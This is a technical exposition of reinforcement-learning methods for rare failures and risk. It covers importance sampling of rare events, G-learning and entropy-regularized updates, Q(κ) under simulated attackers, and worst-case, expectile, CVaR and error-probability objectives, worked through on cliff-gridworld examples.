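The best failure rate to simulate depends on how much of a state's value comes from the rare event. On the shortcut, failures contribute 0.001 × (−10,004) = −10.004 and clean crossings contribute 0.999 × (−4) = −3.996. Failures therefore account for 10.004/14, or 71.5%, of the value, so the simulator should make 71.5% of crossings fail. At that rate, the weighted return is −14 whether or not the crossing fails, so a single crossing gives the exact value.

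Nobody can set this rate in advance without already knowing the value. The algorithm, REASA, therefore starts at q = 0.5 and keeps two running averages for each state: T, the contribution of rare events, and U, the contribution of ordinary moves. After each move it sets

q = |T| / (|T| + |U|),

within limits that keep q away from 0 and 1. On the shortcut, one crossing of each type is enough to give 71.5%. The published rule needs a small precaution, though. After a first clean crossing, T is still zero, so q drops to its lower limit and failures may become rarer than in reality. Keeping q at 0.5 until both types have occurred would avoid this.

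Setting the failure rate too high can also make the weighted returns vary more than they would if the rate were left unchanged. If 99.99% of simulated crossings failed, each clean crossing would have a weight of 9,990, and the weighted returns would have a standard deviation of about 400.

The shortcut is an unusually easy case because each type of crossing has only one possible return. Returns usually vary within each type, and REASA can't remove that variation because it controls only how often rare events occur.

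### Random chains and a ten-city network

Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on randomly generated problems with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. Each ordinary state led to seven others, and to the rare one with probability 0.001. Ordinary rewards averaged about 1 and the reward for entering the rare state averaged 10,000, so the rare event was a large gain instead of a failure, but the arithmetic is the same. With γ = 0.7, the rare event raises the value of a state from roughly 3 to 37.

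For each step of REASA, ordinary temporal-difference learning received 2,300 real steps, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. REASA still gave better estimates, averaged over 70 runs. It also did nearly as well as an older algorithm, ASA, which works only if every transition probability is known and can be controlled.

Over the 5,000 steps shown in the results, the ordinary learner would have seen about 11,500 rare events, more than the total number of steps REASA took, so a shortage of events can't fully explain the ordinary learner's larger errors. Each event also moves its estimate by a fraction of 10,000 points, as a failure did in the forget-and-return cycle at the shortcut. REASA's weights make these jumps much smaller.

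The second test simulated a telecommunications network of ten North American cities, connected by nine links with no backup routes. Any broken link therefore cut off some traffic and led to a large penalty. Each link failed with probability 1/1460 per day, or about once every four years, and stayed down for 12 hours on average. The policy never built new links and added capacity only when a link reached 90% of its limit.

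REASA raised the daily chance of at least one failure to 0.155, so each link failed about once every 54 days. Frank and colleagues give the natural chance as 0.00896, but nine independent links would give about 0.0062. The error may be only in the text, since ordinary temporal-difference learning eventually reached the same value estimate as REASA. Temporal-difference learning took much longer, and its estimates varied widely before they converged. Each episode covered ten simulated years, and the simulator had to work out the traffic routes for every day, so faster convergence saved a lot of computing time.

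Here REASA improved the estimate of how good a fixed policy was, while the network stayed the same. In the thesis, Frank combined REASA with SARSA to learn which links to build, and found almost no improvement over SARSA alone. The agent first built far too many links and then learned to remove some. In a network with many backup routes, a broken link loses no traffic, so the agent learned very little from more frequent failures.

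### What the designer has to know

REASA needs the true failure probability. If the shortcut failed three times in a thousand crossings but the designer entered 0.001, the weighted average penalty from failures would be 10 points per crossing instead of 30. Running the simulator longer wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The method is useful when the designer knows the failure probability p but not the loss L, as in the network, where the loss depends on which link breaks and how much traffic it carries. A designer who knew both could just multiply them. The method also requires a simulator in which the designer can change the failure rate without changing anything else.

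The rare event also can't depend on the agent's action, but an agent on the textbook cliff falls because it moves down. If a fixed policy falls only through random exploration, the designer could treat the random moves as part of the environment, as Sutton and Barto did with their slippery grid. This doesn't work for an agent that is still learning, because it may also step off the cliff when "down" has the highest estimated value.

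### Learning the policy and the conditions together

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removed the need for a fixed policy. It alternates between improving the policy and changing the simulated conditions, such as the wind around a helicopter. It chooses conditions that reduce the variance of the policy updates, so the designer doesn't have to specify which events matter. However, calculating the weights still requires the true probability of each condition, and the algorithm must encounter an event before it can learn that the event is important.

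One test of OFFER used a modified version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary learner improved in normal episodes but made negligible progress overall. If penalties before scaling are similar in both types of episode, the rare episodes account for about 91% of the expected penalty.

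OFFER raised the frequency of rare episodes to about 80% when the agent could tell which type of episode it was in, and to about 90% when it couldn't. Averaged over 48 runs, it performed much better than the ordinary learner, although it improved more slowly in normal episodes at first. It also trained a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was only occasionally within reach, a task the ordinary learner couldn't solve.

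### Treating the environment as an opponent

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced accelerated policy evaluation, which goes back to evaluating a fixed policy but allows failures to depend on the agent's actions. It treats the environment as an opponent that chooses a disturbance at every step, after seeing the state and the action.

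The opponent multiplies each disturbance's true probability by the factor by which that disturbance raises the estimated chance of failure. Suppose the chance of failure from the current state is 1%, and a disturbance with a true probability of 1% would raise it to 50%. The opponent then chooses that disturbance half the time, because it accounts for half of all failures from that state. The designer needs to know each disturbance's true probability, but doesn't have to identify the dangerous ones beforehand.

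Xu and colleagues tried this on a small gridworld where the environment controlled the position of a lava cell. The trained agent failed in about four of every thousand episodes. Their method's estimate settled after an average of 8,884 steps, compared with 78,300 for ordinary sampling, and varied less between runs.

In a harder test, a car turned left across traffic with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. The method raised the crash rate in simulation to 75% and converged within about 1,000 episodes. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But across five runs, the method's estimates of the crash probability had a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million, larger than the probability itself, so a single run gives only a rough idea of the risk.

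A competing method produced crashes even more often but greatly underestimated their probability. Xu and colleagues suspect that it found only some of the ways to crash. A simulator that produces many failures can therefore still underestimate the risk.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) also adapted the simulated disturbances to the current state. On four systems that make decisions in sequence, their method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than ordinary sampling or earlier importance sampling methods.

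Sometimes the simulator doesn't need to change. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, studied a version of temporal-difference learning that combines information from all the observed moves between states. They proved that the number of moves it needs can grow only polynomially with the number of states, even when the error of ordinary sampling grows exponentially. This helps when a failure follows a series of more common steps, but it wouldn't help much on the shortcut, where the failure happens in a single step.

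### Training on rare failures

More recent work uses rare-event sampling to train robots as well as to evaluate them. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to predict which situations would make a robot fail. The researchers used the network's scores to choose more dangerous situations for training, then adjusted how often each one appeared in the training batches to approximate its true frequency.

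Failure rates fell by 59–67% in tests of walking and handling objects, and by 8–25% for robots controlled by models that process images and language. These figures compare the final systems with the robots' original policies, so they include the benefit of extra training. In three of the five test areas, the method also led to lower failure rates than similar training on randomly chosen situations.

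Concentrating training on failures can make performance worse in normal situations. In a simple classification task, He et al. compared two training sets of equal size. With the set that had more varied rare cases, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 77.2% on rare cases missing from the other set, but fell from 92.4% to 70.8% on normal cases. For most of their robots, they therefore kept the original policy for normal situations and switched to the newly trained one when the predicted risk was high.

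Near misses can also provide useful training data. University of Michigan Engineering's *self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite av algorithm training* (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% after researchers made better use of simulated near misses alongside crashes.

When rare failures come from the agent's own random choices, importance sampling has to change the probabilities of its actions, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a simulator raises the chance of stepping down from each of the ten edge cells on the textbook grid from 2.5% to 25%, and lowers the chance of going right from 92.5% to 70%. The agent then makes ten moves to the right in a row about 3% of the time, and each of these crossings has a weight of about 16. Longer sequences can have much larger weights, which make the estimate unreliable.

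In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address this problem for large neural networks by altering the network's parameters to make a chosen event more likely, while limiting how unstable the estimate becomes. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

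## Learning rules that plan for mistaken or disturbed moves

Importance sampling changes how often failures happen in a simulator. A designer can also change the update rule so that the agent values each cell as if some later moves will go wrong. SARSA and Expected SARSA already do this with the agent's own exploratory moves, but the reason for caution fades as exploration decreases. G-learning, entropy regularization and Q(κ) include bad moves in the update target separately from the exploration rate ε.

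We can compare directly with the earlier targets for Q-learning and Expected SARSA by using cells X and Y on the textbook cliff grid, with the exact edge-route values already in the table.

### G-learning's soft update

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, designed G-learning to reduce maximization bias. Instead of valuing the next state by its highest estimate from the outset, it starts with something close to a plain average over the actions and gradually moves towards the maximum. Written for rewards, its update is

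G(s,a) ← G(s,a) + α [ r + (γ/β) log Σ_b ρ(b|s′) e^(βG(s′,b)) − G(s,a) ].

G(s,a) plays the same role as Q(s,a), and log is the natural logarithm. The prior policy ρ is fixed before learning starts, and Fox and colleagues give every action the same probability in it. As β approaches zero, the value of s′ approaches the average of its action values. As β grows, the value of s′ approaches the highest of them, and G-learning becomes Q-learning.

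The formula comes from giving the agent an information penalty for departing from ρ. With four actions, the penalty is log(4/3)/β, or 0.29/β, for ruling out one action and choosing evenly among the rest, and 1.39/β for always choosing the same action. Next to the cliff, the agent has to rule out stepping down, so it incurs a large information penalty there when β is small.

With β = 0.1, the value of Y is

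10 × log[ (e^(−0.6) + 2e^(−0.8) + e^(−11.3)) / 4 ] = −10.16,

and the target for going right from X is −11.16. The next table gives the targets for other values of β.

| β | Right from X | Up from X |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | −34.75 | −10 |
| 0.01 | −26.13 | −10.00 |
| 0.1 | −11.16 | −9.95 |
| 1 | −8.15 | −9.57 |
| Very large | −7 | −9 |

These targets come from a single update. Repeated updates with the same β also make the detour look worse, because keeping to any route has an information cost. In an approximate solution for the whole grid at β = 0.1, the agent climbs to the middle row at the start and follows a 15-step path. From X, however, it would continue right. The route from the start returns to the edge when β exceeds about 0.14.

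Fox and colleagues set β = kt, where t is the number of updates and k is a positive constant. They proved that G-learning converges for any fixed β, but relied on experiments to support using a growing β. On an 8 × 8 grid with random slides and noisy step costs, G-learning's estimates had less bias and smaller errors than those of Q-learning and Double Q-learning.

### G-learning on a cliff

Fox and colleagues compared Q-learning, Expected SARSA and G-learning on a cliff gridworld with a penalty of 1 point per step and only 5 for a fall, using ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 250,000 updates. Q-learning agents tended to walk along the edge, while Expected SARSA agents soon learned to avoid it. G-learning agents avoided it even better, and their value estimates converged to the correct ones faster than those of the other two methods.

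The comparison gave G-learning a small advantage, because the researchers chose k from five preliminary runs in which the agent could also fall. The test is also less convincing about convergence than about early caution. The researchers give k as 10⁻⁶ for the cliff, so β would have reached only 0.25 after 250,000 updates. On the textbook grid, the target for going right from X would still be −9.37 at that point, well below −7. Unless the printed coefficient is wrong, the final estimates can't have fully matched the values of the best policy.

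G-learning's caution is temporary by design. Once β is large, the agent learns the shortest route, which takes 13 steps along the cliff edge. But β and ε follow separate schedules, so the agent can learn this route while ε is still 0.1. It then falls as often as an exploring Q-learning agent. Someone who wants to avoid falls during training would have to reduce ε before β gets too large.

### Rewarding a spread of actions

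Entropy regularization also uses the soft update, but normally fixes the temperature τ, which controls how soft the update is. The agent maximizes its return plus τ times the total entropy of its policy along its path. The policy's entropy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it chooses evenly among all the available actions.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain why rewarding entropy keeps an agent away from failure. In a cell with four safe actions, a policy's entropy can reach log 4 (1.39). In a cell beside the cliff, only three actions are safe, so the entropy of a policy that never falls can reach only log 3 (1.10). This lower limit gives the agent a reason to avoid cells beside the cliff. It also slightly lowers the value of moving towards them from cells farther away,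 so the effect spreads outward.

With a uniform prior and τ = 1/β, this target differs from G-learning's only by a constant, γτ log 4. At τ = 10, the targets are 2.70 for going right from X and 3.91 for going up. Both are 13.86 higher than in G-learning, so a single update ranks the two moves in the same order.

The constant does matter over a whole episode, because the agent collects it at every step. On the textbook grid, where reaching the goal ends the episode, a temperature above about 0.7 could make it more rewarding to wander forever than to finish. Massiani and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent keep collecting entropy after it reaches the goal. G-learning avoids it by measuring entropy relative to the prior, so moving at random earns no bonus.

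### The penalty an entropy bonus requires

*Safe Value Functions* showed that without entropy, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe when moves are deterministic. Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result with entropy. At any temperature, a finite penalty can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level δ and bring the policy as close as desired to the one the agent would follow if unsafe moves were impossible. The probability never reaches zero, because a soft policy gives every action some chance.

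Above some finite penalty, however, the agent's most likely action in each state is exactly the same as with the fence. An agent that always takes its most likely action after training is therefore safe, provided nothing disturbs it.

Their proof gives a penalty of the form

A + τ [ B + log(1/δ) ] / c,

where A, B and c depend on the rewards, the number of actions, the discount factor and how the environment charges for failure. The required penalty rises in proportion to the temperature. But making δ ten times smaller adds only 2.3τ/c, so making falls very rare is fairly cheap.

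On Massiani and colleagues' own cliff grid, the formula gives a far larger penalty than needed. With four actions and γ = 0.95, B is about 111, so at temperature τ = 4 the formula gives a penalty of more than 440. In their computed results, however, a penalty of roughly 16 or less was enough to make the most likely actions safe at temperatures up to about 30.

### What the entropy experiments show

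That grid has three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and a column of goal cells on the right. As the temperature rose from 1 to 4 to 8, the most likely route moved farther from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal. When the agent maximized entropy alone, it went from the left side to the top left corner and never reached the goal. The researchers calculated these policies from full knowledge of the grid, so the results don't show how many falls an agent would need to learn them.

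They also trained simulated robots without disturbance and then tested them with random noise added to their actions. One task was to balance a pendulum. The reward favored leaning towards an angle too steep for the motor to hold, and the agent failed if the pendulum tipped 90° from upright. The researchers trained 25 agents at each temperature and tested each one for 100 episodes, with the agent always taking its most likely action.

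With noise of up to 1.6, compared with a maximum control input of 2, agents avoided failure in 0% of episodes when trained at τ = 0.1, 76% at τ = 0.4 and 100% at τ = 0.9. This is good evidence that agents stay cautious after they stop acting randomly, and that their caution helps against disturbances they never met in training. The more cautious agents earned a lower return because they kept the pendulum closer to upright.

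The results were less consistent for a one-legged hopping robot. With noise of up to 0.6, the success rate rose from 19% at τ = 0.1 to 82% at τ = 0.8, but varied widely between training runs. At high temperatures, some robots avoided falling by standing still, which counted as success.

Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature τ during training if the aim is a robust policy. G-learning's schedule does lower it, because it raises β, which equals 1/τ. The same soft update can therefore produce temporary caution if the temperature falls during training, or lasting caution if the designer keeps it fixed.

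Later methods also reward an agent for visiting a variety of states. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that this improves robustness to disturbances that affect related parts of the environment together.

### When the goal lies through a narrow gap

A preference for states with many safe actions can also make an agent fail. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small problem. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one, and the agent then picks again. In the good state, it earns 1 point for a number from −0.1 to 0.1 and loses 20 for any other. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whatever it picks.

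The best policy goes through the good state and earns 1 point. But at a temperature of 1, the policy that maximizes return plus entropy favors the bad state. There the agent can spread its choices over a range ten times as wide, which adds log 10, or about 2.3 points, while the good outcome is only 2 points better. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method with an entropy bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, a standard method that doesn't maximize entropy in this way, learned to choose the good one.

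This fits the penalty theorem. The same arithmetic gives a break-even penalty of about 1.3 for the bad state, so the problem's penalty of 1 is too small for its temperature. But in a real task, the designer may not know that a certain loss needs a larger penalty until the agent has learned to accept that loss.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SAC and PPO on simulated robots, with five runs per task. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks, including a version of the hopping robot. A modified SAC that ignored the entropy bonus wherever it strongly changed the value estimates mostly corrected the mistakes with the vehicle and quadrotor. This supports the explanation that the bonus caused those mistakes, although the researchers don't consider the modification practical for larger problems.

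### Planning for another controller

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, suppose that something else occasionally takes control of the agent, such as an attacker or a faulty component. In their Q(κ) method, the other controller chooses the next action with probability κ, and always chooses the one with the lowest estimated value. The value of the next state is therefore

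V(s′) = (1 − κ) max_b Q(s′,b) + κ min_b Q(s′,b).

With κ = 0.1, the value of Y is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−113) = −16.7, and the target for going right from X is −17.7. The target for going up is only −9.2, because the worst move from the cell above X just wastes time.

The general version allows other kinds of controller. If the other controller picks at random from all the actions, the target equals Expected SARSA's with ε = κ. But κ describes an assumed disturbance, so the designer can keep it at 0.1 after reducing ε to zero. Klima and colleagues note that Q(κ) resembles an earlier method, Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning.

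Q(κ) provably converges to a robust set of values if κ stays fixed, and to Q-learning's values if κ shrinks to zero. The proofs assume a discount factor below 1, although the experiments had no discounting. With a fixed κ, the agent stays cautious after exploration ends.

The earlier break-even formulas apply to the textbook grid with κ in place of ε/4, because the other controller always steps down from the edge. At L = 100, Q(κ) should leave the edge when κ exceeds about 0.002 and move to the top row at about 0.04. When no disturbance occurs, its agent would take two extra steps with κ = 0.01 and four with κ = 0.1.

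### Testing Q(κ) under attack

Klima and colleagues tested Q(κ) on a cliff with the textbook rewards, setting both ε and κ to 0.1. They also tested Expected SARSA(κ), which adds the same attacker to Expected SARSA's target. During the first 100 training episodes, both methods earned more than the standard methods, especially when an attacker controlled 10% of moves. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

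In another test, the agents trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced them in 50,000 test episodes. The attack probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and κ was set to match. On the cliff, the new methods compared well overall, but SARSA or Expected SARSA sometimes did about as well. The researchers attribute this to the small number of safe routes. The methods' similar targets also help explain it. With κ = 0.025, the target for going right from X is −9.675 under Q(κ) and −9.775 under Expected SARSA.

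The results were clearer in a second environment, where two learners jointly controlled a robot on a grid with puddles. Stepping into a puddle brought a penalty of 100. Q-learning found a path of six moves. With κ = 0.01, Q(κ) also took six moves but stayed farther from the puddles. With κ = 0.1, it took eight moves. Q(κ) did better than the standard methods at every attack probability tested.

The agent doesn't need to know the attack probability exactly. When the researchers kept κ at 0.1 and varied the true probability from 0.025 to 0.2, the new methods still did better in most cases. On the cliff, these methods performed about as well as SARSA, whose results varied much more between runs.

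Q(κ) can learn to prepare for attacks without experiencing one, but the agent must still fall off the cliff to learn that it is dangerous. Until the agent has stepped down from Y, its table holds no low value for the other controller to choose. For the same reason, the rule helps little with the shortcut that fails once in a thousand crossings until the agent has seen it fail.

### How each target responds to a larger penalty

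The rules differ most when the penalty grows. The next table uses the same edge-route values for X and Y, first with L = 100 and then with L = 10,000.

| Rule | Right from X, L = 100 | Right from X, L = 10,000 | Up from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −7 | −7 | −9 |
| Expected SARSA, ε = 0.1 | −9.78 | −257.3 | −9.1 |
| G-learning, β = 0.1 | −11.16 | −11.16 | −9.95 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 10 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 3.91 |
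| Q(κ), κ = 0.1 | −17.7 | −1,007.7 | −9.2 |

Q(κ) and Expected SARSA give the fall a fixed weight, so their targets drop in proportion to L. In the soft updates, the weight of a bad action shrinks exponentially as its value drops. At L = 100, stepping down contributes almost nothing to the sum, and the agent loses little more than the use of one action. Raising L further makes the soft policy less likely to step off the cliff but doesn't move its route farther from the edge. For a wider margin, the designer has to raise the temperature and then check that the penalty is still large enough.

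## Learning rules that weigh bad outcomes more heavily

Q(κ) and the soft updates account for moves that go wrong, but an agent that compares routes by their average return has no reason to choose the safer of two routes with the same average. At the junction, for example, the shortcut takes four moves but fails once in a thousand crossings, while the detour always takes six. When the penalty L is 2,000, both routes have a mean return of −6.

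A designer who wants the agent to take the detour can raise the penalty L or change what the agent maximizes. Raising L above 2,000 makes the detour better on average. The two approaches differ on a third route, a muddy path that takes two moves half the time and ten moves the other half, with no chance of failure. Its mean return is also −6, and raising L doesn't affect it, but an agent that weighs all bad outcomes more heavily would avoid it.

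There are four common alternatives to the mean:

- The worst case is the lowest return that can occur.
- An expectile is an average that gives shortfalls more weight than gains. At level η, shortfalls get weight 1 − η and gains get weight η, so η = 0.5 gives the ordinary mean.
- The probability of an error state is the chance that the agent ever enters a state the designer has marked as a failure.
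- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction φ of returns, such as the worst 5%.

| Objective | Shortcut | Detour | Muddy path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, L = 2,000 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Mean, L = 4,000 | −8 | −6 | −6 |
| Worst case | −2,004 | −6 | −10 |
| Expectile, η = 0.1 | −21.9 | −6 | −9.2 |
| Probability of an error state | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, φ = 5% | −44 | −6 | −10 |

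All four alternatives favor the detour over the shortcut, but they differ greatly in how long a detour the agent would accept. With the expectile, it would accept a detour of up to 21 moves, with CVaR up to 43, and with the worst case up to 2,003. An agent that only minimized the probability of an error would accept a detour of any length.

### Keeping the worst result

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Q̂-learning ("Q-hat-learning"), a counterpart to Q-learning for the worst case. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update as

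Q(s,a) ← min{ Q(s,a), r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) }.

The agent replaces a Q-table entry only when the new target is lower. This update needs no step size, but the initial values must be optimistic because an entry can never rise. Initial values of zero work on the cliff grid because every reward there is negative.

At the junction, the first failure lowers the shortcut's entry from −4 to −2,004, where it stays. An ordinary Q-learning agent with α = 0.1 would go back to the shortcut after 44 clean crossings. The Q̂-learning agent never prefers it again, and would avoid it permanently even if L were 1,000 and the shortcut were better on average.

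On the textbook cliff grid, Q̂-learning learns the same route along the edge as Q-learning, whatever the penalty. Moves never slip, so each action in each cell has only one possible outcome, and the worst outcome is also the average. A random step off the edge lowers only the learned value of stepping down from that cell, not the value of moving along the edge.

The same reasoning applies to expectiles and CVaR if they measure only the randomness of the environment. The probability of reaching an error state doesn't help either, because a greedy agent on firm ground never falls from any of the three routes.

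Tosatto describes Q̂-learning as too pessimistic and presents Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning as a milder version. Gaskett's method can change the route when the agent never slips because, like Q(κ), it gives some weight to the worst action in the next cell. Q̂-learning instead uses the worst outcome of the action the agent chose.

Slippery ground causes the opposite problem. If a slip can replace any move with any of the four directions, every action in a cell has the same worst outcome, however small the slip probability. With discounting, the four entries for each cell eventually become equal, so the agent has no basis for choosing between actions. Without discounting, the entries keep decreasing, because the agent can fall off the cliff any number of times in one episode.

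Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, also observe that every policy on their own slippery grid has the same worst outcome. They found that variance was no better at identifying risky policies there. A policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

Judging routes only by their worst case can even lead an agent to choose the more dangerous one. If the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of the same failure, its worst return would be −2,006, slightly lower than the shortcut's −2,004. The agent would then prefer the shortcut, which fails a thousand times as often. Geibel and Wysotzki note that Heger also proposed a criterion that ignores outcomes below a chosen probability. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, the agent would ignore the detour's failures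 but still count the shortcut's.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

A less extreme rule changes how far the agent moves its estimate after each result. The temporal-difference error, δ, is the gap between the target and the old estimate:

δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a).

Ordinary Q-learning adds αδ to the estimate. The asymmetric version uses

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 2α(1 − η)δ if δ is negative, and

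Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 2αηδ if δ is positive.

With η = 0.1, the agent multiplies negative errors by 1.8 and positive ones by 0.2. Geibel and Wysotzki describe an earlier algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that transforms these errors, using a parameter that sets whether the agent avoids or seeks risk. They point out that there is no explicit formula for how the parameter affects the values.

For a single random step, the value the rule settles on is easy to calculate, because it is the expectile. The weighted gains and shortfalls around it must balance. If y is the shortcut's value, then

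0.1 × 0.999 × (−4 − y) = 0.9 × 0.001 × (y + 2,004),

which gives y = −21.9. An agent that maximized the mean would reach the same value if the failure probability were about 0.0089 instead of 0.001. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, a 2014 paper, describes this effect more generally: applying a utility function to the errors in effect transforms the probabilities of moves as well as the rewards.

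The rule also makes the agent take longer to return to the shortcut after a failure. With α = 0.1, the first failure lowers the shortcut's estimate from −4 to −364, compared with −204 under the ordinary rule. Each clean crossing removes only 2% of the remaining gap to −4, instead of 10%, so the agent needs 258 clean crossings before it prefers the shortcut again. It therefore prefers the detour on roughly 90% of its passes, up from 62%.

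Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, prove that a closely related update converges under the same step-size conditions as ordinary Q-learning. Their version assumes discounting and evaluates a given policy, so it averages over that policy's actions in s′ instead of taking the maximum. They don't count the agent's own random choices as risk, because doing so could discourage exploration.

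### Setting a limit on the chance of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki object to putting some failures on the same scale as ordinary rewards. They argue that it seems wrong to treat a fatal explosion at a chemical plant as a reduction in the plant's yield. The designer also can't tell from a large penalty how likely the explosion is.

They therefore keep two tables. The first holds ordinary action values, Q, with no penalty for errors. The second, which we can call R, holds the estimated probability of ending in an error state. The agent learns R in much the same way as Q, except that an error counts as 1 and everything else as 0. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

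ξ Q(s,a) − R(s,a),

where ξ sets the weight of ordinary reward.

At the junction, the shortcut has Q = −4 and R = 0.001, while the detour has Q = −6 and R = 0. The agent takes the shortcut if 2ξ > 0.001, or ξ > 0.0005. A penalty of 1/ξ leads to the same choice, and the break-even point is again 2,000. Geibel and Wysotzki show that the two methods are equivalent in general if rewards and errors have the same discount factor.

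The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability of an error, ω, instead of a penalty, and the algorithm uses this limit to set the weight, ξ. It starts with ξ = 0, which minimizes risk and shows whether the limit is achievable. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state exceeds ω.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along the left and bottom sides. One goal was in the far corner and the other was next to the error states. Each move had a 21% chance of going in one of the three other directions. The reward for reaching a goal was 1, γ was 0.9 and ω was 0.13.

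The lowest-risk policy had an average value of 0.442 over the starting cells. The highest-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit in two cells. The algorithm stopped at a weight of ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that kept every starting cell within the limit. If rewards and errors were discounted equally, this weight would correspond to a penalty of about 1.6.

The test discounted rewards but not errors, so the algorithm was not guaranteed to converge. A version that discounted both during learning found the same policy. The method considers only policies that always take the same action in a given state, although the best policy under a risk limit may sometimes need to choose actions at random.

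### The worst few percent

CVaR is easier to interpret than an expectile because the designer chooses a fraction of returns. On the shortcut, for φ of at least 0.001, it equals

−4 − 2,000 × 0.001/φ = −4 − 2/φ.

The shortcut's CVaR, the average of the worst fraction φ of its returns, is −6 when φ is 100%, −24 at 10% and −44 at 5%. At 0.1%, every return in that fraction is a failure, and CVaR falls to −2,004. CVaR is the same for all failure probabilities at or above φ, so at φ = 5%, a shortcut that failed on 5% of crossings would have the same CVaR as one that failed on half of them.

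CVaR is harder to learn than an expectile, because a single estimate isn't enough. Luo and Delage have the agent learn a threshold, v, with a fraction φ of targets below it. For each new target T, the agent then moves the CVaR estimate towards

v − max(0, v − T)/φ.

They prove that this converges if the agent adjusts the threshold much faster than the CVaR estimate and both estimates stay bounded. In each proof, they also assume that rewards have a continuous distribution, but the cliff rewards do not have one.

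When more than one step is random, the designer must also decide where to apply the risk measure. Static CVaR applies it once to the return of the whole episode, so the best action may depend on what has already happened. Dynamic CVaR applies it again at every step, so the agent can choose its action from the current state alone. Luo and Delage use the dynamic form for both expectiles and CVaR.

### A cliff with slides

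Luo and Delage tested their method on a cliff grid where a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. In the row next to the cliff, the agent has a 20% chance of sliding into the cliff each time it moves left or right. On the textbook layout, an agent that tried to cross all ten of those cells would fall about 89% of the time. In six cells of the middle row, the agent has a 10% chance of sliding into the row below when it moves sideways. They designed the grid so that the path along the middle row is best on average and a longer path is the risk-averse choice.

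They used a level of 0.05 for expectiles and 0.1 for CVaR, with γ = 0.999. During training, they regularly sampled ten episodes and recorded how many followed the risk-averse path, then averaged the results over ten runs. Both of their algorithms learned that path, as did Exp-PPO, an earlier expectile method, but the new algorithms learned it faster. They reported the results only as curves, without exact rates.

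The test provides less information about falls than its layout suggests. Agents slide only on sideways moves, so an agent that slides out of the middle lane can climb back up without risk. A well-trained agent can therefore avoid falling on either route. The routes differ mainly in that the middle lane's length is less predictable.

Suppose each slide adds one move. The middle lane then takes 15.6 moves on average, compared with 17 along the top row. The dynamic measures make it look much worse:

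| Measure | Middle lane | Top row |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −15.6 | −17 |
| Static CVaR, φ = 10% | −17.2 | −17 |
| Dynamic expectile, η = 0.05 | −19.1 | −17 |
| Dynamic CVaR, φ = 10% | −21 | −17 |

At each of the six cells, the slide makes up exactly the worst 10% of outcomes, so dynamic CVaR values the lane as though the agent slid at all six, which would happen about once in a million crossings. A designer who chose φ = 10% to average the worst tenth of episodes would get a far more cautious agent than intended.

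The researchers also used neural networks to land a simulated spacecraft and balance a pendulum, with random rewards in one part of each environment. The expectile and CVaR methods both learned to avoid the noisy region in each task, but CVaR was harder to tune and performed slightly worse than the risk-neutral baseline on the landing task. The researchers selected much milder levels than on the grids, 0.3 and 0.4 for expectiles and 0.9 for CVaR. At φ = 0.9, the shortcut's value would be −6.2, barely below its mean.

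### SARSA with a risk indicator

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) keep SARSA's update but change how the agent chooses actions. In each state, they turn the action values and their latest targets into two probability distributions over the actions. They then use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into the other that minimizes the total transport distance. An action's risk indicator, U(s,a), is the net amount of probability moved to or from that action, divided by that distance. The agent ranks actions by Q(s,a) − βU(s,a), where β sets the strength of the adjustment.

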